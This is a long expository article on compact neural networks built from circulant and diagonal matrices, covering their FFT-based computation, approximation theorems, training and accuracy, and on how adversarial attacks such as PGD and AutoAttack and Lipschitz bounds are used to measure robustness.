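# Compact neural networks: training with fewer parameters, the cost in accuracy, and the effect on adversarial robustness

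## What do "compact" and "robust" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a function, computed in layers, that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Each layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\rho$ to each entry, giving $\rho(Wx + b)$. A common choice of $\rho$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the entries of $W$ and $b$, called the network's parameters, until the outputs match known labels on a large set of examples. A compact network uses fewer parameters than an ordinary one, or parameters that need less memory or computation. A network is robust if its output stays correct when someone alters the input slightly to cause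 an error.

Interest in compact networks grew as networks got larger. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had about 61 million parameters, and the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, contrasts that growth with the limited memory of phones and other small devices, and argues that a network used for critical decisions has to be hard to fool as well as small.

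### Four ways to be small

"Compact" can refer to a network's number of parameters, the bits it stores, the arithmetic it requires, or its running time. For example, a dense layer, in which every entry of $W$ is free, with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights and 1,024 biases, so 1,049,600 parameters. At 32 bits per number, the weights fill 4 mebibytes of memory. Applying them to one input takes 1,048,576 multiplications, each with an addition; *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) follows the common convention of counting each such pair as one operation. The running time depends on the machine.

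A network can have fewer parameters without needing less computation. If ten consecutive layers of about 1.05 million parameters each share the same matrix and biases, the parameter count drops from about 10.5 million to 1.05 million, but the network still performs ten matrix products, so the amount of arithmetic is unchanged. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) discusses a real design of this kind, the Universal Transformer, which reuses one set of weights at every layer. It does well on quality per parameter but much less well on quality per operation. Sharing weights also saves little memory during training, because computing gradients requires keeping every layer's intermediate output.

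The number of operations can also be a poor guide to running time. Zeros scattered through a weight matrix reduce the operations needed, but Dehghani and colleagues point out that the speed-up is much smaller, since fetching numbers from memory takes current hardware longer than multiplying them. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image and reuse it at every position. One series of tests ran from a 300-by-300 image with a 1-by-1 kernel to a 10-by-10 image with a 30-by-30 kernel. With 50 channels in and out, both extremes require 225 million operations, though the first has 2,500 weights and the second 2.25 million. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, equal operation counts did not give equal times, because the card spreads work over image positions more easily than work inside the kernel. A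 published formula for converting operations into time was also inaccurate, because the measured times jumped and oscillated.

There are several ways to make a network smaller. The simplest is to use fewer or narrower layers. Another is to use structured matrices, which follow a pattern, so a few numbers determine all the entries. In a circulant matrix, for example, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so 1,024 numbers determine a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix. Pruning sets individual weights, or whole neurons or filters, to zero and removes them. A low-rank layer stores its matrix as a product of two thin matrices. Quantization keeps every weight but stores each in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

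For the 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, the routes that act on a single matrix work out like this (a KiB is 1,024 bytes):

| Form of the matrix | Numbers stored | Memory | Operations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 bits each | 1,048,576 | 4,096 KiB | 1,048,576 |
| Dense, 8 bits each | 1,048,576 | 1,024 KiB | 1,048,576 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 104,858 | 410 KiB, plus their positions | 104,858, if the hardware skips zeros |
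| Rank 32 | 65,536 | 256 KiB | 65,536 |
| Circulant | 1,024 | 4 KiB | 1,048,576, if multiplied out in full |

### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the network mislabels it. For an image $x$ that the network labels correctly, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that has valid pixel values and receives a wrong label. The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the attack budget. Most papers measure distance with the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so an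 $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

The usual budgets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, well over the $\ell_2$ budget. But the $\ell_2$ budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is the share under attack. Because neither budget contains the other, a figure for robust accuracy means little without its norm and $\varepsilon$.

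To find adversarial examples, most researchers use projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a network with parameters $\theta$ does worse on input $x$ with correct label $y$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each step is

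$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It moves each pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that the gradient shows will increase the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within the limit, and the cycle repeats. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one large step. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

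The same procedure drives the main defence. Adversarial training looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input, and in the outer minimum the trainer chooses parameters that keep the average loss on these changed inputs low. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, since seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every update.

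### Why a weak attack flatters a network

Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against attacks of increasing strength. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Another attack might succeed where these failed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a higher limit.

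Gradient masking occurs when the network's gradients carry no useful information for an attack. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that exist well within the budget, so the network looks more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on this effect. It broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The paper also lists signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker without access to the weights does better than one with access, or a much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

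Croce and Hein explain one way that PGD can fail. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. As that probability nears 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 pushes the probability towards 1 without changing the network's answers, so it can disable PGD without removing any adversarial examples. One CIFAR-10 network had this vanishing-gradient problem, with 79.67% robust accuracy against a gradient attack on cross-entropy but 40.22% against a mixed set of attacks. Its designers had reported 43.17%, close to the lower figure. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

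That mixed set is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores; an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer; and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without tuning it to any of them. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points below for 13. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) treats AutoAttack as the current reference test. Because it is still a set of attacks, it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

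### How far a layer stretches a change

The alternative to searching for a bad input is to prove that none exists within some distance. For that one needs to know how much the network can magnify a change. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ turns (1, 1) into (6, 6), which is six times as long, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. These two directions are at right angles, and $W$ stretches every other direction by a factor between 2 and 6. The factors 6 and 2 are the singular values of $W$, and the largest, 6, is its spectral norm. Its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, here 3. An attacker who can change the input by a length of 0.1 can change the output by 0.6 along (1, 1), but only by 0.2 along (1, −1). Multiplying every entry of $W$ by ten would raise the spectral norm to 60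 but leave the condition number at 3, because the condition number measures only how unevenly a layer stretches its inputs.

The Lipschitz constant carries the idea over to a whole network. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, and for a single matrix, measured in $\ell_2$, it equals the spectral norm. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound for the network. The bound can be loose. Let a second layer have the matrix

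$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which also has singular values 6 and 2 but stretches most along (1, −1). The product bound is 36. Applied one straight after the other, the two matrices stretch every direction by exactly 12, since each is weak where the other is strong. With a ReLU between them the true constant is 20. Finding that 20 means checking every pattern of entries that the ReLU might set to zero: four patterns here, but up to $2^{1024}$ for a layer of 1,024. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the exact problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, so in practice people work with bounds.

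A Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Suppose the top score leads its nearest rival by a margin $m$. An attacker has to close that gap, and an output change of length $s$ can close at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$ of it, by lowering one score and raising the other equally. Araujo gives the resulting rule, from Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018), that a network with Lipschitz constant $K$ keeps its answer under any input change shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$. With a margin of 3, the true constant of 20 gives a radius of 0.106. The looser bound of 36 gives 0.059, which is also correct but smaller than it needs to be. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 doesn't change the radius, because the margin and the constant grow by the same factor.

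None of these quantities depends on the parameter count alone. For example, replacing $W$ with a matrix whose four entries are all 3 keeps the strong direction and drops the weak one. The new matrix can be rebuilt from a single stored number, but its spectral norm is still 6.

### Two opposite expectations

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reports that making a network smaller increased robustness in some experiments and reduced it in others. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) still describes the research as "equivocal".

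Compactness might help or hurt robustness. Araujo attributes the instability of large networks to their complexity and expressive power, and on that view a network with fewer free parameters has fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. But a robust network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each image, which is harder than getting the image itself right, and a small network may not have the capacity for it. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, assigned every input to the same class.

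## How can circulant and diagonal matrices replace a dense weight matrix?

A circulant layer is an ordinary layer whose weight matrix is circulant, so the first column, a vector $c = (c_0, c_1, \ldots, c_{n-1})$, determines all the others. In this matrix, $\mathrm{circ}(c)$, each later column is the one before it moved down by one place with wrap-around. With $c = (1, 2, 0, 0)$ this gives

$$\mathrm{circ}(c) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

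The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $c_{i-j}$, where a negative index counts back from the end of the vector. The product $y = \mathrm{circ}(c)\,x$ therefore has entries

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} c_{i-j}\, x_j.$$

This operation is circular convolution. The weight between an input and an output depends only on how many places the input lies before the output on a circle of $n$ places. In the example, each output is the input at the same position plus twice the input one place earlier, and the last input counts as the one before the first. For $x = (1, 0, -1, 2)$, the four outputs are $1 + 2\cdot 2 = 5$, $0 + 2\cdot 1 = 2$, $-1 + 2\cdot 0 = -1$ and $2 + 2\cdot(-1) = 0$, so $y = (5, 2, -1, 0)$.

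Convolutional layers use almost the same operation as circulant layers, but in two dimensions and with a kernel a few pixels wide. In a circulant layer, the vector $c$ is as long as the input, so every output can depend on every input, as in a dense layer. *An Exploration of Parameter Redundancy in Deep Networks with Circulant Projections* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2015) proposed circulant layers as a substitute for the large dense layers that combine information from a whole image. Most designs add a diagonal matrix, which at width 1,024 raises the number of stored values from 1,024 to 2,048, compared with 1,048,576 for a dense layer.

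### The product through the Fourier transform

Multiplying out the sum above takes $n^2$ operations, as many as for a dense matrix. The discrete Fourier transform offers a shortcut. It rewrites a list of $n$ numbers as a mixture of $n$ waves, where wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the length of the list:

$$\hat{x}_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} x_j\, e^{-2\pi i jk/n}.$$

Each $\hat{x}_k$ is a complex number that gives the size and phase of one wave. Shifting such a wave round the circle only multiplies it by a constant. A circulant matrix adds up shifted copies of its input, so a wave that goes in comes out as the same wave times some factor, and the factor turns out to be $\hat{c}_k$. In matrix form, with $F$ for the transform,

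$$\mathrm{circ}(c) = F^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat{c})\,F.$$

To multiply by a circulant matrix, then, one transforms both vectors, multiplies them entry by entry, and transforms back. For $n = 4$ the constant $e^{-2\pi i/4}$ is $-i$, and the example runs as follows:

| Wave $k$ | $\hat{c}_k$ | $\hat{x}_k$ | Product $\hat{y}_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3$ | $2$ | $6$ |
| 1 | $1-2i$ | $2+2i$ | $6-2i$ |
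| 2 | $-1$ | $-2$ | $2$ |
| 3 | $1+2i$ | $2-2i$ | $6+2i$ |

The first entry of $y$ is the average of the four products, $(6 + 6 - 2i + 2 + 6 + 2i)/4 = 5$. The inverse transform gives 2, −1 and 0 for the others, in agreement with the direct calculation. (The same factors $\hat{c}_k$ also determine the layer's spectral norm, which matters later for robustness.)

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes the transform in a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$. For $n = 1{,}024$, the base-2 logarithm is 10, so $n \log n$ is about 10,000, whereas $n^2$ is about a million.

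Training can use the same shortcut. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$. Each number $c_k$ appears once in every row of the matrix, and its gradient adds up the contributions from all $n$ places:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k} = \sum_{i} g_i\, x_{i-k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i c_{i-j}\, g_i.$$

The second formula gives the gradient that the layer passes back to earlier layers. Both formulas are circular convolutions with one of the vectors reversed, so the FFT also computes each in $n \log n$ steps. The computer never has to build the full matrix, even during training. A diagonal matrix with entries $d$ adds little computation. If $y = \mathrm{diag}(d)\,\mathrm{circ}(c)\,x$, the gradient for $d$ is the entrywise product of $g$ and $\mathrm{circ}(c)\,x$.

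Measured times improve much less than these counts do. Cheng and colleagues timed the training of AlexNet with dense and with circulant layers of several widths. At 1,024 units per layer, circulant layers stored a thousandth as many weights but cut the time per image by only 15%, from 2.97 to 2.52 milliseconds. At 4,096 units, AlexNet's own width, the time fell from 3.84 to 2.79 milliseconds, and at 16,384 from 19.5 to 5.43. Part of the reason is that the layers they replaced accounted for only 20 to 30% of AlexNet's computation. Most of the computation was in the convolutional layers, which they left unchanged.

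Memory traffic also limits the speed of these layers. Moczulski, Denil and colleagues (2015), in *ACDC*, analysed a closely related layer on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card. At width 1,024, their layer needs about 55,000 arithmetic operations per input, against 2.1 million for a dense layer, counting additions and multiplications separately. But the card can perform about 20 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, and the structured layer requires only about seven per byte, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Moczulski and colleagues still estimated that their layer would run up to ten times faster than a dense one working at the card's theoretical peak, though it was much slower at widths that aren't powers of two.

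In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, described as faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November the company proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The transform needs at least a constant times $n\sqrt{\log n}$ such steps, and a constant times $n(\log n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ is enough for any $\varepsilon > 0$ (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). The proof has a machine-checked version in Lean.

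This changes nothing in practice yet for circulant layers. At $n = 1{,}024$ the square root of the logarithm is about 3.2, so even a perfect implementation would save at most a factor of about three, ignoring constant factors that nobody has worked out. The model also allows weights of any size or precision and, as Maier points out, leaves out the time spent moving data, which limited the speed of the layer that Moczulski and colleagues measured.

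### Why the diagonal is there

A circulant matrix can represent only a limited set of linear maps. Its rows all have the same sum, so equal inputs produce equal outputs, and shifting the input only shifts the output. Stacking more circulant matrices doesn't help, because their Fourier factors multiply and the product is another circulant matrix. Placing a diagonal matrix between them generally makes the product non-circulant, because the diagonal matrix can scale each position differently.

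Cheng and colleagues used a layer that computes $\rho(\mathrm{circ}(c)\,Dx)$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random before training and then fixed. Each sign takes one bit to store and needs no gradient. Without the signs, the error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rose from 0.95% to 2.45%, and the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 16.71% to 21.33%. The same networks with dense layers had errors of 0.92% on MNIST and 15.60% on CIFAR-10.

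Layers with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs need a small adjustment. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it computes as many outputs as inputs and discards the extras. If it has more outputs than inputs, it pads the input with zeros to match the number of outputs.

The main test used AlexNet on the ImageNet 2010 dataset, which has a thousand classes. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's top-ranked label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five top-ranked labels.

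| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, dense layers | 42.8% | 17.1% | 233.2 MB |
| Circulant layers | 44.1% | 19.4% | 20.5 MB |
| Circulant layers, 16,384 units wide | 43.2% | 17.8% | 20.7 MB |
| Dense layers, narrowed to the same memory | 65.3% | 37.2% | 20.7 MB |

The last row is the most informative. A dense layer that fits into so little memory must be very narrow, which limits the information it can pass on from the convolutional layers, while a circulant layer can keep its full width in the same memory. Training the circulant weights also matters. When $c$ was fixed at random values and only the convolutional and output layers were trained, top-1 error was 62.8%. Dropout, which silences random units during training to prevent overfitting, raised the circulant network's top-5 error from 19.4% to 20.3%. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that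 the smaller network overfits less.

Still, the circulant layers sat between trained convolutional layers and an ordinary output layer, which together hold nearly all of the remaining 20 megabytes. The experiment shows that AlexNet's two big dense layers were highly redundant, but it does not test how much a network made mostly of circulant layers could learn.

### AFDF and ACDC

Moczulski and colleagues made the diagonal trainable and stacked many of these layers. Their AFDF layer multiplies the input by a diagonal matrix $A$, takes the Fourier transform, multiplies by a second diagonal matrix $D$ and transforms back. The last three steps are equivalent to multiplying by a circulant matrix, but the layer trains the entries of $D$ directly. Each AFDF layer therefore has $2n$ trainable complex parameters.

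The idea came partly from optics. A lens can perform a Fourier transform on a light wave, and a patterned plate between two lens systems multiplies each component of the transformed wave by its own factor. Together, they multiply the original wave by a circulant matrix. Optics researchers had already asked which linear operations a series of such devices could produce.

For actual networks, Moczulski and colleagues switched to a variant called ACDC. It replaces the Fourier transform with the discrete cosine transform, which keeps real inputs real. Complex numbers would have doubled the data to move through memory, and most neural network software at the time supported only real numbers. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, they replaced two dense layers holding more than 41 million parameters with twelve ACDC layers, separated by ReLUs and fixed permutations of the entries. The twelve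 layers had 165,888 parameters in total. Top-1 error on ImageNet was 43.26%, 0.67 percentage points worse than the original, and the whole network shrank from 58.7 to 9.7 million parameters.

This result is good, but it comes from a slightly different kind of matrix. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding and Training Deep Diagonal Circulant Neural Networks* that the cosine transform doesn't diagonalize circulant matrices, so an ACDC layer contains no circulant matrix and the theory for AFDF doesn't cover it. They also object that CaffeNet's many other layers make it hard to tell how much the ACDC layers contribute. Their own networks combine true circulant matrices with trainable diagonal ones, and the next section covers their training.

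### Smaller blocks

Going from a million weights to a thousand is a large jump, and many uses call for something in between. A block-circulant matrix provides it. One cuts the $n$-by-$n$ matrix into square blocks of side $b$ and makes each block circulant with its own vector. There are $(n/b)^2$ blocks with $b$ numbers each, so the matrix stores $n^2/b$ numbers. For $n = 1{,}024$:

| Block size $b$ | Numbers stored | Reduction |
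|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1,048,576 | none |
| 8 | 131,072 | 8 times |
| 64 | 16,384 | 64 times |
| 1,024 (one circulant matrix) | 1,024 | 1,024 times |

Larger blocks save more storage but constrain the layer more. CirCNN, a hardware and software design from 2017, used this scheme in both dense and convolutional layers, and CircConv followed in 2019 with a version for convolutions. *Two-Valued Symmetric Circulant Matrices* (Amathi, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) credits CirCNN with a speed-up of five to nine times at negligible loss of accuracy on networks including AlexNet. It also gives CirCNN's storage as proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$, which holds only if the blocks grow with the matrix. At a fixed block size $b$, storage still grows as $n^2$, reduced by a factor of $b$.

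Amathi and colleagues limited an entire circulant layer to only two distinct values. On MNIST, their network has 7,852 parameters, compared with 623,290 in the dense version, and accuracy falls from 97.6% to 93.5%. On MIT-BIH, a set of heartbeat recordings, the parameter count falls from 24,709 to 942 and accuracy from 97.6% to 93.1%. The error rate nearly triples in both cases, although they call the accuracy comparable.

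An ordinary dense layer from MNIST's 784 pixels to ten classes has 7,850 parameters including biases, which leaves only two of the network's parameters for the circulant layer. Such a dense layer can classify around 92% of the digits correctly on its own. The circulant layer therefore seems to contribute very little, and its small size is weak evidence of what circulant layers can achieve in general.

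### Which matrices can a few factors reach?

One diagonal and one circulant matrix have $2n$ free numbers between them, and a general matrix has $n^2$, so a single pair can't imitate every dense layer. Longer products can. Huhtanen and Perämäki proved in 2015 that for any $n$-by-$n$ complex matrix $A$ and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$ there are $2n-1$ matrices, alternately circulant and diagonal, with

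$$\| B_1 B_2 \cdots B_{2n-1} - A \| < \epsilon.$$

The norm here is the spectral norm. Almost every matrix has an exact factorization of this kind, and the tolerance is needed only for the exceptions. Moczulski and colleagues used the result to show that $n$ consecutive AFDF layers can approximate any linear operation.

However, the theorem does not provide a way to compress every matrix. Each factor stores $n$ numbers, so $2n-1$ factors store $2n^2 - n$, nearly twice as many as the dense matrix. A better proof might reduce the number of factors, but not enough to save storage. Any method that can represent every $n \times n$ matrix needs at least $n^2$ free numbers. A product of $m$ factors has at most $m(n-1)+1$, because scale can be shifted from one factor to another. It therefore needs at least $n+1$ factors, which together store more than $n^2$ numbers.

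Moczulski and colleagues trained stacks of ACDC layers to reproduce a random 32-by-32 matrix, using data generated from it. Sixteen layers gave a reasonable approximation, provided that each diagonal started close to all ones. That is half of the 32 layers that the theory for AFDF would call for, but it also saves no parameters, because sixteen layers with 64 numbers each store 1,024 numbers, exactly as many as the matrix. The target was also fairly easy to approximate. Its entries were random numbers between 0 and 1, so it was roughly a matrix with one half in every place, which is circulant, plus random variation. The constant part accounts for about three quarters of the sum of the squared entries. The experiment does show that gradient descent can find good factors, which the theorem does not establish.

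Araujo and colleagues cite findings that weight matrices in trained networks have mostly near-zero singular values, so low-rank matrices can approximate them well. They proved a sharper result for the low-rank case: if $A$ has rank at most $k$, and $k$ divides $n$, then $4k+1$ alternating circulant and diagonal factors are enough to approximate it as closely as one likes.

Rank 1 shows how this can work. A matrix of rank 1 has the form $uv^\top$, with entry $u_i v_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. If $J$ is the matrix with 1 in every place, then

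$$uv^\top = \mathrm{diag}(u)\, J\, \mathrm{diag}(v),$$

and $J$ is circulant. Putting an identity matrix, which is also circulant, at each end gives the five factors that the formula $4k+1$ allows. Here a sensible program would store only $u$ and $v$, since the other factors are known in advance. For higher ranks, where the factors have to represent a sum of several such terms, the general bound gives these counts at $n = 1{,}024$:

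| Matrix to approximate | Circulant and diagonal factors | Numbers they store | Numbers in the usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32 | 129 | 132,096 | 65,536 (two thin matrices) |
| Rank 128 | 513 | 525,312 | 262,144 (two thin matrices) |
| Any | 2,047 | 2,096,128 | 1,048,576 (dense) |

In every row, the factors store about twice as much as the usual form. The comparison is worse for a real matrix, because the theorems allow complex factors and a complex number takes as much space as two real ones. If a layer is known to have low rank, it is better to store it as two thin matrices.

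Araujo and colleagues extended the result from single matrices to whole networks. They define the total rank of a ReLU network as the sum of the ranks of its weight matrices. If a network has width $n$, where $n$ is a power of 2, and total rank $k$, then a diagonal-circulant network of width $n$ and depth at most $9k$ can approximate it to any accuracy on a bounded set of inputs. When the inputs are bounded, a large enough bias makes every entry positive. The ReLU then leaves the shifted signal unchanged and a later bias removes the shift, so several layers in a row can act as one matrix.

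Ten layers of rank 32 have a total rank $k$ of 320, so the theorem's upper limit of $9k$ allows up to 2,880 diagonal-circulant layers. At width 1,024, these would hold 5.9 million weights, compared with 655,360 for the original network in low-rank form and 10.5 million in dense form. Shorter networks may do as well, but the theorem doesn't show when.

Diagonal-circulant layers can represent some full-rank matrices that low-rank layers approximate poorly. For example, the matrix $\mathrm{circ}(0, 1, 0, \ldots, 0)$ shifts every entry of its input by one place. It loses no information, so it has full rank, and all its singular values equal 1. A rank-10 matrix of width 1,024 maps 1,014 independent directions of its input to zero, and the best rank-10 approximation to the shift has an error of 1 in spectral norm, the same as approximating it by zero. A single circulant matrix represents the shift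 exactly, and ten diagonal-circulant pairs store only as many numbers as a rank-10 matrix, 20,480. The small matrix $\mathrm{circ}(1, 2, 0, 0)$ also has full rank, since none of its four factors in the Fourier calculation is zero.

Araujo and colleagues use this to argue that the converse of their network theorem fails, because a ReLU network can need total rank $n$ to imitate even one diagonal-circulant layer. They also write that no total rank, however large, covers all diagonal-circulant networks of a given depth. This can't be right if both kinds of network use a ReLU in every layer, because a diagonal-circulant network of depth $l$ is itself a ReLU network with total rank at most $nl$. The first claim is enough for their purpose. With $2n$ stored numbers, a diagonal-circulant layer can pass on all $n$ dimensions of its input, while a low-rank layer passes on only one.

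Full rank doesn't guarantee that a product is useful, because products of a few factors can represent only a small subset of full-rank matrices. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem of Huhtanen and Perämäki gives no insight into products much shorter than $2n-1$. The rank-based bound of Araujo and colleagues guarantees that products of $m$ factors can represent every matrix of rank up to about $m/4$, but it doesn't identify which full-rank matrices they can represent. Whether these include the matrices a classifier needs depends on the task, and so far researchers have only been able to find out by training such networks.

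## How are deep diagonal-circulant networks trained, and how accurate are they?

A diagonal-circulant network needs many layers to hold a useful number of parameters, because a layer of width $n$ has only $3n$, with $n$ each for the circulant matrix, the diagonal matrix and the biases. Araujo calculates that matching a dense network's parameter count takes about $(n+1)/3$ times as many layers. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, that is more than a thousand layers for every dense layer. The networks in his experiments have at most 40 layers, and even those are hard to train.

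Depth causes two problems. Each layer scales the signal, and if the scaling factor is even slightly below or above one, the signal vanishes or explodes over many layers. Each layer also normally ends in a ReLU, so a deep structured network applies many more nonlinear steps than a dense network with the same number of weights. Araujo and colleagues chose starting weights that keep the signal's size constant, and removed or softened some ReLUs.

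### Starting weights that preserve the signal

The entries of the circulant vector $c$ start as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. Each diagonal entry starts as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the biases start at or near zero. Training then adjusts all of these values.

Take a layer with input $u$ and no bias. Before the nonlinearity, its outputs are

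$$y_i = d_i \sum_j c_{i-j}\, u_j.$$

The entries of $c$ are independent and have mean zero, and $d_i^2 = 1$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = \frac{2}{n} \sum_j u_j^2.$$

In the first layer $u$ is the network's input $x$, and each output has variance $2\|x\|^2/n$. In every later layer, $u$ is the ReLU of the previous layer's output. Suppose that output has variance $v$ at each position. The random signs make positive and negative values equally likely, and the ReLU removes the negative ones, so the average of $u_j^2$ is $v/2$. Adding up $n$ such terms gives

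$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = \frac{2}{n} \cdot n \cdot \frac{v}{2} = v.$$

The variance therefore stays the same at any depth. With $1/n$ instead of $2/n$, it would halve at every layer and fall to about a millionth of its starting value after twenty layers.

The signs also keep a layer's outputs uncorrelated. All the rows of a circulant matrix contain the same $n$ numbers, so without the signs the outputs $y_i$ and $y_{i'}$ would have covariance $\frac{2}{n}\sum_j u_j u_{j+i'-i}$. This sum is large because no $u_j$ is negative after a ReLU. If the values entering the ReLU are independent and normal, every pair of outputs has a correlation of about 0.32. Independent random signs reduce the correlation to zero.

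This result holds on average over random draws, and single draws can differ a lot. If every entry of the input is 1, each output of a circulant layer is plus or minus the sum of the entries of $c$. That sum has variance 2 however wide the layer is, so a single draw can shrink the entire output. A dense layer has $n$ independent sums, which average out. Araujo writes that signal and gradient will not vanish during training, but his proposition covers only the forward signal at the start. Gradients travel back through the transposed matrices, which are also products of circulant and diagonal matrices, so a similar calculation probably applies to them. Nothing guarantees that the signal or the gradient won't vanish after the first few updates.

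### Fewer and milder nonlinearities

Araujo and colleagues then trained networks of various depths on CIFAR-10 with a ReLU after every layer, after every second layer, and so on. In another series, they kept all the activations but used leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a fixed slope. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0 is an ordinary ReLU, and one with a slope of 1 is linear. In both series, deeper networks became trainable as they came closer to being linear. The best accuracy was 56%, with one ReLU every three layers and a leaky slope of 0.5, and they kept these settings for the later experiments.

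This may help partly because three diagonal-circulant layers with no activation between them act as a single matrix with six factors, which can represent more linear maps than a single layer can. Spacing out the ReLUs therefore gives a network with fewer but more expressive layers. On this reading, the twenty-layer network resembles an ordinary network of about seven layers. The ReLUs can't all be removed, because a network with no nonlinearity collapses into one matrix.

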